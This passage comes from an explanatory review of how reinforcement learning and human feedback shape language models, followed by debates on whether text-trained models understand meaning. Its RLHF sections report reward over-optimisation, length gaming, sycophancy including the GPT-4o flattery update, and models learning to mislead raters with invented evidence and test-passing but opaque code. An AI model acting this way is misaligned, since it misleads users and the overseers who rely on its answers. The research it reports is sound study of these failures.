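RLVR therefore added ability when the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that this reconciles the earlier findings. Studies that found that RLVR only brought out existing abilities mostly tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, while those that found new abilities used tasks that pretraining hardly covers.

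They also tested how much the base model has to know beforehand for reinforcement learning to transfer a skill to a new setting. Two problems can have the same arithmetic but different settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. The base model learned problems of up to 20 operations in one setting and saw only the simplest ones in the other. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, later reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill. At 1%, the model learned through reinforcement learning to solve even 20-operation problems in the second setting.

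Mid-training can supply that preparation. Zhang, Neubig and Yue gave several models the same total computing power after pretraining but split it differently between mid-training, which is further text prediction, and reinforcement learning. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, a combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Mostly mid-training with a little reinforcement learning gave the highest pass@1 on problems of the length used in training, while the longest problems needed a larger share of reinforcement learning.

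This may also explain why Qwen models improve so much with RLVR. In a 2025 experiment that Zhang, Neubig and Yue cite, Llama models that first received mid-training on structured reasoning then improved about as much as Qwen models.

### Training from scratch on chess

Chess allows a similar experiment with a richer task, because a program can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and ran reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model received a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

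Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher on puzzles after reinforcement learning. The correlation between their ranking by loss and their ranking by puzzle score was 0.93 with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with a great deal. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster as reinforcement learning continued. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. This result supports Pachocki's thesis better than comparisons between companies do, because every version received the same later training.

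At small budgets, pass@1 was highest when nearly all the computing power went to pretraining, but the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. In the larger models, reinforcement learning hardly changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pretraining raised it.

The researchers could also see how the probability of each legal move changed. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model had favoured. This partly offset the gains, which helps to explain the flat pass@16. If training had simply sharpened the model's preferences, as in Karan and Du's method, the same power would have described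 the change in every position, but the best-fitting power varied widely.

A starting model that makes a certain move 4% of the time can already make it, and has a 48% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts. But small probabilities multiply over a sequence. If a puzzle needs three such moves, the model would solve it about once in 16,000 attempts. If training raised the probability of each move to 50%, the model would solve the puzzle one time in eight. Training would have made a practically impossible task possible by making existing moves more likely. Long programs and proofs have many more steps, so the distinction between raising the odds and adding an ability becomes less useful for them.

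### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Some researchers have begun to move reinforcement learning earlier in training. *RL Excursions* (2026), by Bansal and colleagues, studies how early in pretraining it can begin. Starting too early wastes computing power because the model earns too few rewards. In the chess experiments, models with little pretraining improved only modestly, and extra reinforcement learning did not make up for the weaker start.

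*RLP* (2025), from NVIDIA, gets around the shortage of rewards by using ordinary text. The model writes a short piece of reasoning before predicting the next token, and its reward is the amount by which that reasoning increases the log probability of the actual token. In the earlier example, if the reasoning raised the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.08, the reward would be ln(0.08/0.02), or 1.39. If it lowered the probability, the reward would be negative. This method gets some training signal from every token and doesn't need problems with known answers.

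This method rewards a model for better prediction, which is also what pretraining measures, but it trains the model on reasoning that the model wrote itself. If frontier developers adopt it widely, it will no longer be clear whether an ability came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning.

### When each answer holds

The controlled experiments agree fairly well on what determines the effect of RLVR:

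| State of the base model | Likely effect of RLVR |
|---|---|
| It already solves the problem in a small share of attempts | Success becomes reliable, with little gain at large k and sometimes a loss |
| It almost never solves the problem but has the component skills, and training includes problems slightly beyond its range | It solves problems that the base model fails in 128 attempts |
| It lacks a component skill or method | Little gain until pretraining, mid-training or fine-tuning supplies what is missing |

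Frontier developers probably get a mixture of the first two effects. They use far more reinforcement learning than the public studies did, and a developer that keeps adding harder problems can repeatedly extend the range of problems a model can solve. But no public experiment shows how much of the gain in Claude, GPT or Gemini came from each effect.

A laboratory could test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities by saving a model just before this training and at several points during it, then giving every version the same problems. The problems would have to be newer than all the training text. To exclude lucky guesses, the laboratory could use programs with thorough tests, or proofs that a computer checks line by line. If the earliest version caught up within a few thousand attempts, reinforcement learning had mostly brought out existing abilities, whereas a gap that stayed the same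 or widened would mean it had added some.

A test of whether a base model already has an ability needs a limit on the number of attempts, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and would eventually write any proof by chance. The limit can reasonably be based on compute. Finding a solution that turns up once in a million attempts, at 20,000 tokens each, takes about 20 billion tokens. When finding one answer takes more compute than the training run that made such answers routine, it means little to say that the base model already had the ability.

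The result of a test also depends on the starting model. Developers now include reasoning written by earlier models in mid-training data, so an ability that reinforcement learning created in one generation can be part of the next generation's base model. In a test of the newer model alone, reinforcement learning would then appear only to bring out the ability, even if it had been essential to creating it. The fairest test would start from a base model trained on no machine-written text, such as the one Microsoft tried to build for its first reasoning model.

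## What human feedback changes in a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) hardly changed GPT-4's exam scores, but it changes how a model answers. It makes a model more likely to do what the user asked and to refuse dangerous requests. It also rewards anything else that wins people's approval, such as long answers, flattery and a confident tone.

### Better answers to unfamiliar requests

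*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, using versions of the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and GPT-4 as the judge. The RLHF versions did better at summarising and following instructions, both on requests like those in training and on unfamiliar ones.

Models trained with human feedback extended their lead over supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models on some unfamiliar tasks but not others. When models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles, the performance of both kinds fell by about the same amount. On instructions with several steps, which neither had trained on, the SFT model fell much further behind. Chatbot users often ask for things the training did not cover, so this advantage matters in practice.

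Human feedback also trains a model when not to answer. Raters can prefer a refusal over dangerous advice, or an admission of ignorance over an invented fact. InstructGPT made up information roughly half as often as GPT-3. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content, but the two had different base models, so post-training may not account for the whole difference.

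### Over-optimisation

A reward model is fitted to a limited number of comparisons, so its score is only an estimate of what people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a developer keeps pushing that score up. Having people check every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, fitted smaller reward models to those labels, optimised a language model against each smaller model, and checked the results with the large one.

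The small reward model's score kept rising. The large model's score, which stood for true quality, rose at first, then peaked and fell. The effect is easiest to calculate for *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. True quality then follows

true score = d × (α − β × d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which for best-of-n is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors catch up. (This β is not the penalty weight in the RLHF objective.) With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve looks like this:

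| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance from starting model (d) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The highest-scoring answer is usually among the best when there are only a few, but as the number grows into the thousands, it is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced the same rise and fall, but its formula has ln(d) in place of the second d.

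Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores. The KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits DPO and similar methods.

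Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve, they prove that the improvement can't exceed roughly

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(M)),

where σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a rule of this form accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in results. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln(M), which raises the ceiling by only 41%. Collecting more human judgements therefore helps, but the returns shrink quickly, and moving the model further than the data supports risks making it worse.

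### Longer answers

Length is the simplest feature a reward model can overrate. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with RLHF on three sets of preferences. On questions from WebGPT, an OpenAI project, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To separate length from quality, they sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. They also ran RLHF with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. The win rates below are against the SFT model, as judged by OpenAI models imitating human raters.

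| Preference data | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 53% | 58% | 59% |

Singhal and colleagues found that a reward model fitted to thousands of preferences did no better than a reward based only on length. But length alone doesn't explain the win rates. On WebGPT, the length-only reward produced answers of 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the model reached the target length by writing more descriptively.

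Raising the KL penalty, discarding long answers or rescaling the reward shortened WebGPT answers to between 120 and 128 tokens, and the judge still chose them over the long ones 45 to 49% of the time. These remedies reduced quality more on conversation. Balancing the WebGPT preferences by length removed the reward model's bias towards long answers, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had evidently learned little from that data except to prefer longer answers.

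Newer reward models still have this kind of problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed in one surface feature, such as length or vagueness, and found that the models disagreed with the majority of people 39.4% of the time. The rate fell to 32.5% after further training on pairs in which the answer with the extra feature was marked as worse.

### Flattery

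Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it tells users what they want to hear rather than what is true. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found this behaviour in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

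To find out whether raters were responsible for models' tendency to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They then used these labels to predict the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

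Sharma and colleagues found a similar mixture of preferences in the reward model used for Claude 2. They tested it on 266 common misconceptions, comparing a convincing answer that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the user. The model scored agreement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time.

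Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so pretraining or SFT must have contributed. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input made the chosen answers less sycophantic, which is a partial remedy that takes little effort.

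The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful separately, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, and the users who tried the new version liked it. That user trial could not have revealed the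 problem, because it measured the same approval that training had rewarded. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

In later research, raters' taste is a smaller part of the explanation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. They graded answers in three preference datasets for agreement with the user, and users' claims for validity. A positive number in the table means that the preferred answer was more often the one that agreed more with the user.

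| Preference data | All claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF (paid raters) | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The difference between the last two datasets suggests that a developer can reduce flattery by choosing raters and instructions carefully. Language models that act as judges are another source of flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against scoring rules that either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by 3 percentage points. Across 14 finished models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised it by 7 points without any training. Better preference data can't remove that effect, so developers also have to test models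 with the kind of personal information that will be in their prompts during use.

### Persuasion

A rater who can't tell whether an answer is right has to judge it by how convincing it looks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. Their models answered questions about long stories and wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program.

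After RLHF, people approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the models' answers to questions about stories and 14 points more of their programs, although the models were hardly more accurate. When the reward model was built for the story questions, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The models learned to invent or select evidence to support their answers, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were hard to read.

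In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind this experiment. The software cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens to under 500, which made 86 to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model did not see the story. Neither model could learn which answers were true, so there was little to reward except persuasion. The software also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

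Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller corrections. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the full stories, accuracy hardly improved, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the programming experiment or the tests with people. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation.

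The corrected result is good evidence that ordinary RLHF need not teach a model to mislead when the reward model is given the facts. The original experiment is still relevant to work that raters can't check, such as a long proof or a large program, because they are then much like a judge who hasn't read the story. The obvious remedy is to give raters more time and better tools, and RLVR avoids the problem for tasks that a program can check reliably.

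### Less variety

The advantage Kirk and colleagues found for RLHF came with a loss of variety. They had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after SFT. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. A third measure, based on whether sentences contradicted each other, showed no clear difference.

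One cause is that raters tend to favour familiar text, which *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found and psychologists would expect. If two stories are equally good, raters choose the more typical one slightly more often, so the reward model learns to score typical text higher.

RLHF can then make a model almost always produce what raters only slightly prefer. Suppose that a model writes typical and unusual stories equally often, and that 60% of raters prefer the typical one. An exact reward model scores the typical story higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With a KL penalty of 1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective is a model that writes typical stories 60% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1, the share is 98%. If the original model wrote typical stories 80% of the time, even a penalty of 1 raises the share to 86%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language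 Models with RLHF* (2024) argues more generally that RLHF can wipe out minority preferences even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

According to this theory, raising the KL penalty should preserve variety, but when Kirk and colleagues raised it, both quality and variety fell. The exact solution evidently predicts the results of some real training runs poorly.

Recent studies also suggest that preference training makes models' answers less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning (SFT) preserved variety but direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced it. Afterwards, for 40 to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark, all of a model's sampled answers meant the same thing. Other training data can also make models repetitive. Researchers traced one open model's tendency to write about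 lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

The loss of variety can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose at random among equally likely options, and more than 94% of the replies were the same. In some cases the favourite was over a million times as likely as the alternatives, a gap of more than 14 in natural-log probability. Doubling the temperature would halve a gap of 14 to 7, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one.

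The same models could describe the right probabilities, which helps explain why Zhang and colleagues' remedy works. The remedy is to ask a model for several answers and the probability of each, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied without further training. The models could therefore still produce varied answers, although an ordinary request no longer brought them out.

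### Confidence

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. GPT-4's base model was very well calibrated. On a set of multiple-choice questions, its confidence and accuracy differed by 0.7 percentage points on average. After post-training, the difference was 7.4 points, according to OpenAI.

The training objectives explain why this can happen. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and B is right otherwise. A model trained to predict text gets its lowest average loss, 0.61, by giving A a probability of 70%. Raising that to 99% increases the loss to 1.39, because the loss is much larger whenever B is right. If the model instead receives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, its average reward is 0.58 when it gives A a probability of 70%, 0.696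 at 99%, and 0.70 when it always chooses A. Reinforcement learning can therefore reward certainty even where the evidence is mixed.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this explanation on three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The version trained with both SFT and DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and the one trained with only SFT were better calibrated. Since the three versions share a base model, this is better evidence that preference training harms calibration than the GPT-4 comparison, which covers all of post-training at once.

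The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of post-training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the paper found that models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

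According to the latter paper, benchmarks are also to blame, because most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. On a question with four choices, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. This scoring is simple to implement, but developers have little reason to adopt it while they compete on accuracy alone.

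### Changes inside the network

These changes in behaviour can be large even when training alters the network only slightly. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2 before and after it was trained with DPO to avoid toxic language. The parts of the network that promoted toxic words were almost unchanged, but many small adjustments elsewhere kept them from activating. When the researchers made those parts easier to activate, the toxic language returned.

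Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) compared all the weights of several larger models before and after reinforcement learning, including preference training, and found that only about 5 to 30% had changed. Training only those weights produced nearly the same model. The true share of changed weights may be higher, because models often store weights in a format that rounds away changes smaller than about 0.2%.

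The share of weights that change is a poor measure of how much behaviour changes, since a small adjustment can decide whether a model answers a dangerous request or refuses it. The GPT-2 result is more informative because it shows that an unwanted ability can survive training that hides it. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so the mechanism may differ in current models. If it is similar, anyone who can edit a model's weights may be able to undo its refusals easily, which matters most for models that developers release for download.

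## Whether a model trained on text can understand language

Some researchers argue that words mean nothing to a language model, even if training changes how it uses them. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, cited by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. About 67% agreed when the model could also learn from other data, such as images. The survey took place before ChatGPT's release, and neither question mentioned human feedback.

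### The argument from form and meaning

The best-known argument that text is not enough comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They call the observable part of language its *form*, such as sounds, marks on a page or a model's tokens. Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning connects form with something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. The training data of a language model consist only of form.
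3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information for a learner to work out the connection.

If all three are true, no language model can learn meaning, however much text it reads.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention it can be used to convey. They define understanding as working out i from e. If a guest says "It's cold in here", a host who understands may close the window. The host combines the sentence's conventional meaning, which is about temperature, with knowledge of the room and the guest. A learner that has only text has no access to the guest's intention. According to Bender and Koller, it can't learn the conventional meaning either, because that meaning also connects the sentence to conditions in the world that make it true or false.

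Bender and Koller make the same point with the programming language Java, where the meaning of a program is the output it produces for each input. They argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but not on the output of any program, could not execute a program, because the code doesn't contain the rules for doing so. They concede that real code collections include tests, which list some inputs with the expected outputs, and count these as partial grounding. The premise that training data are pure form is therefore not quite true even of ordinary web text.

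### The octopus, the Chinese room and the parrot

Bender and Koller's main thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself, which works for small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can send "Cool idea, great job!" because B often did. A finds the reply meaningful only because she assumes that someone meant it. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help.

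When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 A's plea, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models produce sensible advice, partly because they were trained on far more text about bears and sticks than two islanders would ever telegraph. This is evidence against Bender and Koller's prediction that a text-only learner's use of language will eventually reveal its lack of understanding, although current models have had other training too. It doesn't refute their claim that meaning can't be learned from text alone. They discussed a similar case, suggesting that if programs trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, accurate translation might not require understanding.

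In 1980, the philosopher John Searle argued that a program could answer questions well without understanding them. In his *Chinese room* thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a library of books. The answers look like those of a Chinese speaker, but Searle argues that nothing in the room understands them. His argument applies to any program, whatever its training data.

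In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything without a person to interpret them, a question he called the *symbol grounding problem*. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unknown symbols, so at least some symbols need a connection to the world. Harnad proposed making that connection through the senses, and expected neural networks to help. Unlike Searle, who doubted that any program could understand, he identified a missing part that engineers might add.

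The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means involving chance. In the paper's account, a language model strings pieces of language together according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning, and readers supply the meaning, as A does for the octopus. A model that writes entirely new sentences could still be a stochastic parrot in this sense.

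### Meaning as relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that meaning has to connect words to things outside language. "Justice" has a meaning although nobody can point to it, and so does "perpetual motion machine" although none can exist. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the stamps people have seen. A stamp could be transparent, larger than a house or purely electronic, and people would still pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them. According to *conceptual role* theory, which Piantadosi and Hill favour, relations like these between concepts make up most of a concept's meaning.

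Piantadosi and Hill also reject the premise that form carries too little information. People's concepts shaped the text, so a learner may be able to work backwards from the text to the relations between those concepts. Similarly, a physicist can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity produced that movement. Whether a particular model has recovered these relations depends on how its internal states relate to one another, which can't be determined from its training data and objective. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models' concepts fully match people's. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, so the octopus would lack part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like, but would still have the rest.

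Bender and Koller had anticipated this reply. They accept that a model can learn similarities and other relations between words, but consider these only a weak reflection of meaning. To see what relations leave out, suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written. The two words would relate to the rest of the language in the same pattern as before, so a learner with only text could never tell which word names which side. Most words have no such counterpart, and their relations to other words rule out many more possibilities, but narrowing down what a word could refer to is not the same as connecting it to something.

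Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept conceptual role theory only for very few words, such as "and", whose meaning arguably consists entirely of the inferences they allow. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the theory traditionally requires a grasp of inferences and of how concepts combine. Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence does not show such a grasp, only that models' similarity ratings for words roughly match people's.

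These objections refute the idea that meaning consists entirely of relations. Piantadosi and Hill need only the weaker claim that a text-trained model has part of meaning, which the objections do not refute. That claim does not settle how large a part a model needs before "understanding" is the right word.

### Reference through a speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but deny that a model's training data are form alone. In their example, ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, a logic student who has read one mistaken sentence about the mathematician Peano, texts the same words. Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved the result, but the ants haven't said anything.

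Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, and Luke couldn't tell the two men apart. Yet "Peano" in the message still refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this with a theory from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, in which a word's history determines what it refers to. Luke learned the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. Putnam illustrated the theory with a distant planet where people use "water" exactly as English speakers did before anyone knew its chemistry, but the liquid in the lakes is a different substance. The two groups have the same beliefs and draw the same inferences, yet their words refer to different liquids. The example is also a problem for the view that relations between concepts determine everything about meaning.

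The text a model learns from has the same kind of history, and the model doesn't need to know that history any more than Luke does. The deciding question is whether the model belongs to the speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen think its ordinary-looking conversation is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument.

Mandelkern and Linzen's reply can prove only so much about understanding, because a word can refer even when its speaker knows very little. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. They also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything. A follower of Harnad can add that people who learn a word second-hand already have other words that they learned from experience. Luke has met people and seen proofs of some kind, whereas a text-only model learned every word second-hand.

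Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that a shared history can't determine what a speaker means on a particular occasion. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, so her intention must have helped to determine what she said. "Bat" has both meanings in English, so the language alone doesn't determine which one applies. The same problem arises with "she" in a sentence about two women, and with "tall", which can mean tall for a five-year-old or tall for an adult. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model has no intentions, nothing determines what its sentences mean.

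They extend the argument to words with only one meaning. Any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker's intention is also needed to determine which language's conventions apply. They accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's output, but not that the output means anything by itself.

The weaker half of this argument is the claim that models have nothing that could function as an intention. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a model's internal state for "bat" can begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text. If such a state also causes the model to write the word, something inside the model has picked out one meaning. Piantadosi and Hill would count this as one kind of intention,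 since the words come from an internal representation of what they mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also require an attitude towards an audience. Because people disagree about what an intention is, the ambiguity examples alone can't settle whether models have them.

### Whether later training makes a difference

Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained to predict text. They explicitly exclude models later trained on data that contain more than form, such as reading-comprehension questions with marked answers, and allow that these models might learn some aspects of meaning. They allow the same for models trained on text combined with images, as many current models are. The argument therefore applies to a text-only base model but not, as it stands, to the versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini that people use.

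How much the training method matters depends on what meaning requires. For Piantadosi and Hill, training matters only through the internal states it produces. Mandelkern and Linzen mention a 2021 argument by the philosopher Patrick Butlin that chatbots can refer but plain language models can't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye direct their argument at finished products such as ChatGPT, so they evidently don't think later training supplies the missing intentions.

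Coelho Mollo and Millière give feedback the largest role. They argue that an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

- It carries information about that thing. The connection can be indirect, and text provides it because people wrote the text in response to the world. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on what others have told them.
- It has the *function* of carrying that information, because evolution or learning preserved it for doing so. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts survived by pumping it. Functions make errors possible, since a heart that stops pumping has failed at something.

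Text prediction seems to give a model only the function of predicting text. If a web page wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the right prediction for that page. If people instead compare two answers and choose the more accurate one, training on their choices strengthens whatever internal states led the model to answer "Canberra". Success then depends on a fact about Australia, so these states acquire the function of tracking that fact. "Sydney" becomes an error even where it would be a likely next word. The effect would be the same whether the model is trained on these choices with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO).

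Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that text prediction alone can sometimes do this too. For example, a model that learns to predict moves in a board game may do best by keeping track of the board. They expect this to happen mostly in narrow areas with fixed rules.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too minor to create meaning where there was none, because it isn't why language models are so impressive. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, similarly argues that fine-tuning controls a model's output without changing its internal representations much. The small changes researchers have found inside models after preference training are consistent with this. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and ability are separate. Simple animals have internal states that are about the world, while an impressive system might have none.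 A small amount of training can therefore give states a new function without adding much skill.

This reply has an odd consequence, which its proponents accept. Suppose one model went through pretraining and feedback, and another reached exactly the same parameters by chance during pretraining alone. They would give the same answers to every question, but some of the first model's internal states would be about the world and the second model's identical states would not. If so, this kind of meaning can't explain why one model performs better than another. Even if feedback makes a model's words meaningful, that isn't evidence that feedback produced its abilities.

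A more practical objection is that people reward answers they approve of, which aren't always true. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example avoids this problem because its judges rank answers only by accuracy. The reward model for Claude 2 sometimes scored agreement with a user's misconception above a correction. Internal states that survived such training may have the function of tracking what a person wants to hear. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects where feedback has emphasised accuracy, and they consider the older philosophical worry about what exactly a state represents misguided. But the difference between tracking facts and tracking approval matters here, because the two lead to different answers whenever the rater is wrong.

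The dispute has continued since the final version of their paper appeared in February 2026. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that the only grounding that matters here is a connection to things in the world, but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

### Running code and using tools

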